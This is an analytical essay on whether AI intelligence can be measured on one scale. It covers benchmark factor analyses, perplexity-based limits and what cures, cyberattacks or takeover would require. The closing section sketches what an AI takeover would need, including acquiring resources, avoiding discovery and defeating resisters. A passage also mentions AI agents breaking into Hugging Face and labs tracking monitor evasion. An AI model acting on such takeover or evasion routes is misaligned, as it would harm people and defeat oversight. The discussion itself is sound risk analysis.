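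Other traps concern who picks the goal, and why. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves a judgement about what people should want from machines, but definitions such as Legg and Hutter's present it as a technical matter. Goals also become popular because they bring money or attention. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of top scores on popular tests as examples, and they are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles for this reason. The people who will have to live with AI, and the experts it is supposed to replace, have little say in choosing the goal.

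They call the remaining trap "generality debt". Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and somebody has to decide later, when doing so takes more work. The word "general" hides the problem, because researchers use it in at least eight senses, from handling many tasks to accepting many kinds of data.

Instead of AGI, they want researchers to choose many specific goals, involve more people in choosing them and share computing power more evenly. They acknowledge the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, and can't rule out that one would help. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which they oppose. They also think the word has acquired associations that no definition will remove, so interested parties can project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto it to gain power and resources.

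Generality debt matters for safety because nobody can test a system under its normal operating conditions if its maker advertises it as able to do anything. An engineer can test a lift by loading it a little beyond its rated weight, but such a system has no equivalent of a rated weight. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this point from earlier critics of AGI. It counts against the promise of a dependable general assistant, but it is also a reason to worry more about general systems.

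Their argument yields few predictions. It implies that a field aiming at AGI will do worse research than one with many specific goals, and the results of 2026 can't settle that. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a company trying to build AGI, while AlphaFold came from a project with one clear aim. Nobody has tried dividing computing power the way they recommend. But they were right that the term "AGI" would cause confusion, as the conflicting reports about GPT-6 Astra showed.

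### Lengths, minerals and IQ scores

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) that whatever intelligence is, "the assumption that it comes in quantities has never been earned." He declines to define intelligence, noting that Legg and Hutter once collected some 70 definitions.

Brock borrows a test from Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that anyone who claims to measure an attribute must first show that it is a quantity and then find a way to measure it. Michell thought psychologists had skipped the first step. To be a quantity, an attribute must have amounts that can be both ranked and added together.

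Length passes because a two-metre plank and a three-metre plank laid end to end make five metres, and every metre of a road is the same length.

The Mohs scale of hardness fails. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which, and the numbers say nothing about how much harder one is than another. An instrument called a sclerometer gives a finer measurement:

| Mineral | Mohs number | Hardness by sclerometer |
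|---|---|---|
| Quartz | 7 | 100 |
| Topaz | 8 | 200 |
| Corundum | 9 | 400 |
| Diamond | 10 | 1,500 |

Each step on the Mohs scale is one point, but the last step in the table is eleven times as large as the first, which the Mohs numbers alone don't show.

An IQ score also gives a rank. Testers set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people. But a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, because nobody has defined what "twice" would mean. The score means even less for a machine far more intelligent than any person. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, while hardly anyone is more than six above it.

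The Mohs example shows only that a scale can rank without measuring. Hardness itself might still be a quantity, and so might intelligence. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, makes the stronger claim that mental abilities form rankings whose steps differ in kind. He compares them to prison security. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it also has better guards. We can rank the three, but it makes little sense to ask whether the guards add as much security as the higher wall did. Similarly, the knowledge needed to get from multiplication to algebra in a mathematics test differs from the knowledge needed to get from algebra to calculus.

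Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, said much the same in 1905. He wrote that his scale gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and did not, strictly speaking, measure anything. Lewis Terman, who adapted it for Americans, underlined those words in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside them.

According to *What are we really measuring?* (2026), psychologists have mostly ignored Michell's criticism and have not refuted it. Some measurement specialists resist it, and *Causal Rasch models* (2013) compares measuring reading ability to taking a temperature. Temperature is an encouraging example for them because people could rank things from cold to hot long before physicists worked out how to measure temperature. Somebody may yet find a way to measure a mental ability like this, but nobody has done so for intelligence as a whole.

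### What happens to the curves

Brock mainly targets Altman's claim that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential, and the test seriously weakens that claim. Suppose four successive models are worth $0.2 billion, $2 billion, $40 billion and $1,600 billion. If we number their intelligence 8, 9, 10 and 11, value grows faster than exponentially. If we number it 1, 10, 200 and 8,000, value grows linearly. Both sets of numbers put the models in the same order, so if intelligence can only be ranked, neither set is more correct, and the super-exponential curve results from the choice of numbers.

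Altman could fix the claim by leaving intelligence out of it. Spending and income are both quantities, so it makes sense to ask whether ten times the spending brings more than ten times the income. Brock objects to using money as a measure of intelligence, since a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. He is right, but an investor who only wants to know about returns doesn't need to measure intelligence.

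Brock makes the same complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", then extrapolated to AGI by 2027. School years mark a sequence of changes in a child, which needn't be equal steps on any scale. Brock's objection doesn't give a different date, and the forecast could still come true even if the argument for it is bad.

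The test also applies to the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's equation gives the rate at which intelligence grows, which makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. If it doesn't, saying that a machine's intelligence doubles every month is meaningless, though one can still say that each new system is better at AI research than the one before and better than any person. The test rules out predicting the future from the shape of a curve, whether the prediction is optimistic or pessimistic.

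OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed the logarithm of perplexity as a shared measure of how capable models are. This can at least be calculated. If a model gave the next word a probability of one in eight, the word carries three bits of surprise. A following word with a probability of one in two adds one bit, for a total of four. But the measure stayed flat in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which shows how much of a model's ability it can miss. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Nobody can tell from a model's total error when it will be able to design a drug or break into a bank.

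AI companies ought to take one consequence of Michell's stronger claim seriously. If the steps in an ability differ in kind, whatever raises it at one level may not raise it at the next, so more computing power could improve a model greatly and then stop helping. That would make both the promised cures and the feared takeover less likely, but the argument gives no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level.

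### Why a ranking is enough

Many claims about AI require only a ranking. To say that a system is better than any human at finding flaws in software, we just need to rank it against people at that one task. Similarly, a diamond saw cuts corundum because diamond is harder, whether or not anyone can measure how much harder. Michell concedes that most practical decisions based on test scores require only a ranking.

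The size of a lead sometimes matters. A program that finds flaws months before the defenders do is much more dangerous than one that finds them slightly sooner. But people can measure what a machine does, including how early it finds flaws, how many it finds and the cost of finding each one, without measuring its intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others.

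Brock had already applied his complaint to claims of danger in September. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) attacks a comparison that Bostrom made in a 2015 radio interview. Bostrom said that gorillas depend on what humans decide because humans are more intelligent, and that people might one day depend on machines in the same way. Brock replies that the comparison gives the listener a picture of helplessness but leaves out which abilities would produce it and how they would become power over people who resist.

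When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they demonstrated an ability relevant to AI risk, and nobody had to define intelligence to recognize it. The break-in didn't show how hacking could lead to lasting control over people. Brock acknowledges that software connected to important systems can be destructive, so his essay is much less reassuring than its title suggests.

He is just as strict about benefits. A system might be brilliant at selling people things they don't need, but its revenue wouldn't show that the buyers were better off. In an interview, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane makes the related complaint that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments we should be having.

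### Fast and slow feedback

Gautam Mukunda, writing for Bloomberg, accepts that AI has become extraordinarily good at some things. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) begins with the Navier–Stokes proof, which took OpenAI's model 88 hours. Mukunda understands why someone extrapolating that trend would expect AI to cure all diseases or threaten humanity. He thinks both expectations rest on an unspoken assumption that intelligence is all you need.

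His first example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos brought together some of the best physicists alive, but it accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. These figures show that the physicists also needed factories, but not that their thinking contributed only 4% of the result, because without it the factories would have had nothing to make.

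He then attributes AI's success at mathematics, programming and weather forecasting to plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers, so mistakes show up before they pile up. The Wright brothers also had quick feedback, because they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because the models he had tested didn't work at full size. Cancer research lacks such quick feedback because experiments on living things can take years.

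Mukunda concludes from this that, because people use AI first where feedback is fastest, the remaining problems are those where intelligence is worth less, and its power is unlikely to keep climbing. He adds that research gets harder as a field matures. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Mukunda makes the most testable argument of these critics. If he is right, AI will keep surprising people in mathematics and code while cancer research speeds up much less. The record of 2026 fits this so far, but he wrote after the Navier–Stokes proof, so his theory explains that result only after the fact. The main test is whether biology speeds up tenfold, as Amodei predicts.

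The wind tunnel complicates his argument, because it shows that the speed of feedback depends partly on how good the researchers are. The Wrights used it to get faster feedback on wings, and without it they would have had to build and fly far more gliders. A clever enough machine might likewise find quicker ways to test a drug, perhaps in tissue grown in a laboratory. This will be harder than it was for wings, and Langley's crash shows what can happen when a small test misleads.

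AI could also progress very quickly despite falling returns. Mukunda mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, in which returns fall as software approaches its limits. The model still gives about a 60% chance that AI research done entirely by machines would fit three years' progress into a single year.

Mukunda's argument, like Kelly's, is weaker against the danger of AI than against the promised cures. He writes that superior thinking can't produce an army, a power grid or a supply chain overnight. But an attacker doesn't have to build a power grid to shut one down, and hacking is mostly coding, which he says is one of the things AI does best.

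## Whether AI ability can be measured on one scale

Steven Pinker thinks the general factor, *g*, is irrelevant to AI. Researchers can partly test his claim by checking whether a model that beats others on one test also tends to beat them on the rest. Hundreds of language models have now taken the same standard tests, called benchmarks, and their scores on different benchmarks are more strongly correlated than people's scores on different tests. Yet in late 2026, AI systems can solve famous mathematics problems, while the best still fails more than half of a set of ordinary freelance projects.

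### How a general factor comes out of test scores

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose many models take tests in algebra, programming and history, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. A researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance, or spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted combination of the three scores that differs most from model to model. This is the first principal component. Here the three tests get equal weights, and the component's share of the total variance is

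(1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 80%

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component carries (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80%, of the variance. The 1 is a test's own variance, and the 2 × 0.7 comes from its correlations with the other two. The remaining 20% reflects differences such as being better at history than at algebra. The first component would carry a third of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated, so a third is the baseline for three tests.

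The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.7 give (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10, or 73%. A related method, factor analysis, tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, and it would give the general factor 70% in both cases. All three percentages describe the same correlations, so small differences between studies mean little.

### The common factor in language models

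*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. In a principal component analysis of the scores, the first component was roughly an average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second mostly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

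Within a family of models that a developer had trained in the same way, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This gives some support to Sam Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, if "intelligence" means an average of these eight scores. Ruan and colleagues also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on tasks where it had to act as an agent.

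The independent researcher David Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies and kept 591. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, while people's scores on mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

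Part of this difference may come from the tests. Nine of the twelve drew their questions from one large exam, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests probably inflated the factor. They also note that models, unlike people, don't get tired or lose concentration, so their scores contain less random error. They called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because the scores might reflect what the models had learned rather than how well they could think.

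*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for stronger models, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing under different names.

In 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a wider range of tests and got a lower figure, with the first component explaining about half the variance. A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst had no name for this combination until a colleague saw it and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all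 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. A model's rank on a programming test therefore predicts its rank on a reasoning test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another programming test. Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the index links benchmarks through the models they share, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks.

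There is some evidence that the common factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied the method to models from different periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four from after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. He thinks AI is developing into a "society of minds" with more varied abilities. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer accepts. Even random scores from four models would often produce a first component that accounts for more than half the variance.

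The number of factors also depends on what the tests cover. An earlier study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are too narrow, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for testing people.

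### Why models might improve at everything together

The correlations between benchmarks could arise because newer models do better at nearly everything, as a model from 2025 does compared with one from 2019. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet are usually better at arithmetic, because foot size and arithmetic skill both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that its correlation figures are higher when the models span many years.

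Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He first found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. He then estimated the score expected from each model's release date and analyzed only how far the model scored above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance in these differences. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern but not most of it.

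Scores on different tests may also rise together because some models are larger than others. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so a linear relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variation in general ability. Ability rose fastest with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Scores may also rise together because models learn from much the same text on the internet, and because companies know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

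Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improving one ability were enough.

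The recent acceleration in AI progress is also evidence against a single scale. According to Epoch AI, it is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to fields where answers are hard to check. If one underlying ability determined performance in every field, progress should have sped up in all of them.

In the deep world, a company that trains a model to be better at chemistry also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. In the contingent world, it could improve the chemistry alone. That would make dangerous abilities easier to avoid but AGI more expensive, since the company would have to pay for every ability separately. This is reassuring only if companies do leave out the dangerous abilities, which may be hard because programming, one of the abilities they most want to sell, is very close to hacking.

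### A perfect correlation with a large gap

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can be very strong even if every model is bad at something. The scores here are invented:

| | Programming | Chemistry questions | Household repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 3 |
| A person | 20 | 40 | 90 |

Among the three models, every correlation between tests is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance. Model C is the best at everything, including repairs, but is still too poor at them to do the job. The calculation doesn't reflect this because it first rescales each test, which removes the difference between a test where models average 60 and one where they average 2. If all the models scored zero at repairs, there would be no differences to correlate, and a researcher would leave that test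 out.

Ilić and Gignac note that psychologists have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A dog that does well on one test for dogs will probably do well on another, but this is no reason to expect it to learn algebra. Similarly, we can't tell which human jobs a model can do from its rank among other models.

The pattern also may not continue outside the range researchers have measured. The models in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median size of about 7 billion parameters and averaged only 18% on a test of school mathematics. Ruan and colleagues' successful prediction for GPT-4 is a good sign that such patterns can extend to more capable models, at least for a while and on similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would run a laboratory or a military campaign.

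### Mathematics and freelance work

To see how uneven AI is, we have to compare it with people on different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animated videos and simple games. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

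An OpenAI model only slightly more advanced than GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Yet GPT-6 Astra usually couldn't match the work of competent freelancers, who can do jobs such as producing an animated video that satisfies a client. Few of those mathematicians could have done that job either. A machine's ability to prove such a theorem therefore doesn't show that it can do every office job.

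The freelance score may make AI look more uneven than it is, because a project can fail if any part of it goes wrong. Suppose a project has five parts and an agent does each one well 84% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only about 42% of the time, which is close to Fable's score. Such an agent might have a moderate error rate that adds up over a long job rather than a serious gap in its abilities. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year also suggests that what agents lacked in 2025 was not a permanent weakness.

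Guessing is a clearer example of how a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that for every 100 questions the model couldn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 and declined the other 41. In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

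As the title indicates, OpenAI was near the top of the firm's overall ranking at the time, so a company can build one of the most capable models without making it good at admitting ignorance. A low rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score zero and be useless. Bad guesses also matter more for some purposes than others. Someone trying to break into a computer can discard a hundred wrong guesses in a few minutes, while a patient may never find out that a confident diagnosis was a guess.

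The gap is smaller than François Chollet expected on ARC-AGI-3, his test of learning in unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, which shows that AI now has some of this ability, though the games are much simpler than most jobs.

### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points, so that 100 would mean AGI. They tested two OpenAI models:

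| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so we can call it more capable without using the total score. The total is harder to defend because equal weights are only one choice among many. Someone who thinks a worker is only as useful as their worst ability would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new.

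These scores are old, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would surely do better on several rows. The zero for storing memories has lasted longer than most weaknesses, and Oriol Vinyals counts learning from experience among the gaps that remain in today's models. Both models scored zero, so the kind of analysis that finds a general factor would also miss this weakness.

### Strange intelligence

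Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a mind has "familiar intelligence" to the extent that it thinks like us, and "strange intelligence" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's because dogs live more as we do and have brains more like ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel know of no stranger intelligence than AI's. They expect its abilities to be uneven even within one subject, so that brilliant work sometimes comes with an obvious mistake.

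Chilson and Schwitzgebel use programs that label photographs as one example. Engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program will give it the wrong label with high confidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 that suggest the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Some researchers have instead concluded that such programs never understood the pictures at all. But people make odd mistakes about pictures too, and nobody takes our weakness for optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence.

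They conclude from this that a sceptic can't use one ridiculous error to show that a system isn't highly intelligent, and an enthusiast can't use one brilliant result to show that it has a broad range of humanlike abilities. This rule is sensible, but people often break it. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that it couldn't find a flaw in a bank's software, and someone who reads about a proof may decide that AI will soon cure cancer.

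The factor studies allow a slightly less strict version of the rule. If a new model does much better than its predecessors on several unrelated tests, it is reasonable to expect it to outperform them on others. The same inference is riskier when comparing a model with people, because researchers have found correlations between scores on different tests only within separate groups, such as people, other species or language models.

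Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as AI is designed differently from the brain. This is plausible, since two very different systems are unlikely to share all the same strengths. But the prediction leaves open which advantages people will keep and how much they will be worth. If people remained better only at folding laundry and recognising a friend's mood, AI would still be a strange intelligence, but it could do nearly everything the companies promise and much of what their critics fear.

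### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed perplexity partly to help companies decide when AI development should slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques, though they look separate, make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data.

Suppose a model gives the next three words in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before it sees them. Multiplying these gives 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and measure it after pretraining.

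According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68.

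Those levels may not be far off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures for 13 models by the testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". OpenAI's loss was hardly moving at the time, but it began to fall faster a few months later.

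OpenAI's leaders want to use such measurements to set limits on AI. The journalist Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on how smart their systems may become and to have safeguards ready before each step up. Under Pachocki's version, each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limits on loss and other measurements rather than on perplexity alone.

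Different companies' perplexity figures aren't comparable, because their models may split text differently into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. If a passage carries 12 bits of surprise and a model splits it into six tokens, each token carries two bits and the perplexity is 4. A model that splits the same passage into four longer tokens has three bits per token and a perplexity of 8, though it predicted the passage equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how the models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also tested its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, so the figures may reflect ability at programming more than at chemistry or persuasion.

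### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage summarises in Japanese in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Companies can change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

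The summary includes figures that support the first point:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o1 and o3 had much more training in reasoning. A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

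*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's concern that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods, and then move much faster once allowed to continue.

Kaplan argues against one number but relies on another, since the index also combines many abilities into a single score. The index is a better summary of what a finished model can do, but a limit on it would have a similar weakness, because a model could become much better at hacking while its average hardly moved. Kaplan seems to recognise this. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall ability alongside two more specific things, how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

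A limit can be useful even if neither company proves that intelligence is one quantity. Doctors use body temperature to decide when a patient needs attention, even though health isn't a single number and some serious illnesses cause no fever. Perplexity could similarly serve as a warning if dangerous abilities usually appeared as it fell, though it would not have shown the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

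## What a decisive advantage needs and what the promised benefits need

Today's AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Whether such systems could cure diseases or take over the world depends on which abilities each would require, and on whether a single system would need all of them.

### Three machines and five abilities

Suppose that only five abilities matter, and that people score 5 on each. Three machines have these ability profiles:

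| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

B dominates people because it beats them on every ability, so it stays ahead however the abilities are weighted. A has a higher average than B but doesn't dominate people, who are better at the last two abilities. A's lead over people therefore depends on the weights. If the last two abilities count for 35% each and the others for 10% each, A's total is 4.8 and people's is 5.

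One task needs a score of 8 on the first two abilities, so only A can do it. Another needs 6 on all five, so only B can do it. B is the machine that is plainly smarter than people, but it can't do the first task, which might be designing a drug or breaking into a bank. A machine can therefore dominate nobody and still do things that no person can.

Together, A and C can do both tasks if each does the parts it is good at. The higher of their two scores is 9 on everything, so as a pair they dominate both B and people. This works only when the task can be divided. One system can design a drug while another writes the application to the regulator, but a negotiator has to follow the argument and judge the other side's mood at the same time.

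A can also work with people. Their best combined scores are 9, 9, 9, 5 and 5, which dominate the scores of people working alone but still aren't enough for the task that needs 6 throughout. Most tools help us in this way. A crane lifts a steel beam, and its operator decides where to put it.

The multidimensionality argument is right that dominance gets harder as the number of abilities grows. If a machine had a 90% chance of being ahead of people on each ability, independently of the others, it would be ahead on all of five abilities 59% of the time, and on all of 50 about 0.5% of the time. But if a psychologist finds that A's first ability is really ten smaller ones, A doesn't become any worse at breaking into banks. So we can't tell from the number of dimensions whether a machine is dangerous or useful.

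### Cures, research and office work

Finding a cure for a disease takes many abilities, from choosing which protein to target to recruiting patients for a trial, but one system doesn't need to have them all. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, and biologists do the rest. A machine like A could contribute a great deal even if it remained very bad at dealing with patients. Laboratory work and trials would still limit how quickly cures are found, as Kelly argues, but that would also be true with a broader machine.

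AI-driven research needs a range of skills within one field. A system that did AI research on its own would have to write programs, do mathematics and judge which experiments are worth the limited computer time. It wouldn't need to know any medicine or be pleasant to talk to. AI-driven research is the promised benefit most closely connected to the danger, because a system that is good at AI research could help build systems with the abilities it lacks.

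Separate programs might be enough to replace most office work, although this promise seems to need a general machine more than any other because an ordinary office job is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each job consists of 20 equally long tasks, and AI can do 18 of them, each with a separate program. No machine could do a whole job, but ten workers would have only 20 tasks left between them, which is one job, so the employer could keep one person and dismiss nine.

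This calculation assumes that employers can divide up jobs at no cost, and they often can't. The person who handles a complaint may need to have been in the meeting that caused it. Somebody also has to check the machine's work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stresses how far a capable model is from a useful product. He says in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether products built on it are useful. The success rates on freelance projects support his point. One general system could avoid some of the trouble of handing work from program to program, so breadth is worth more here than in drug design, but companies could replace a lot of office work without it.

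### Hacking and takeover

A large cyberattack needs less breadth than any of these. In 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. It could only copy itself and destroy data. People had to write it, but AI can now do more of the work of writing such programs.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The signatories sell AI, and several also sell security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sells neither, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) reports that it expects AI-powered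 attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find.

To take over the world, by contrast, an AI system acting without human allies would have to acquire computers and money, avoid discovery or survive it, keep power stations and chip factories running, and defeat the people who tried to stop it. Those people would choose to compete on the abilities where they have the advantage, which against A are the fourth and fifth. They would have no such advantage against B, which is why dominance matters more in a conflict than in a laboratory.

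People who wanted to use AI to take power would need much less from the machine. A government already has soldiers, electricity and officials. If its rivals have these too, the three abilities in which A is superhuman might decide the outcome. A state or a company can hold a decisive strategic advantage, and its staff can make up for whatever the machine does badly.

| Outcome | Main abilities | Does one system need them all? |
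|---|---|---|
| Cures for disease | Biology, chemistry, planning experiments | No, and people can supply the rest |
| Replacing most office work | Many, mostly at an ordinary level | No, if employers can divide up the jobs |
| AI-driven research | Those of one field, such as programming and mathematics | It helps, but a team of systems could share them |
| A large cyberattack | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Few abilities are needed |
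| Takeover by people using AI | Whatever their rivals can't match | No |
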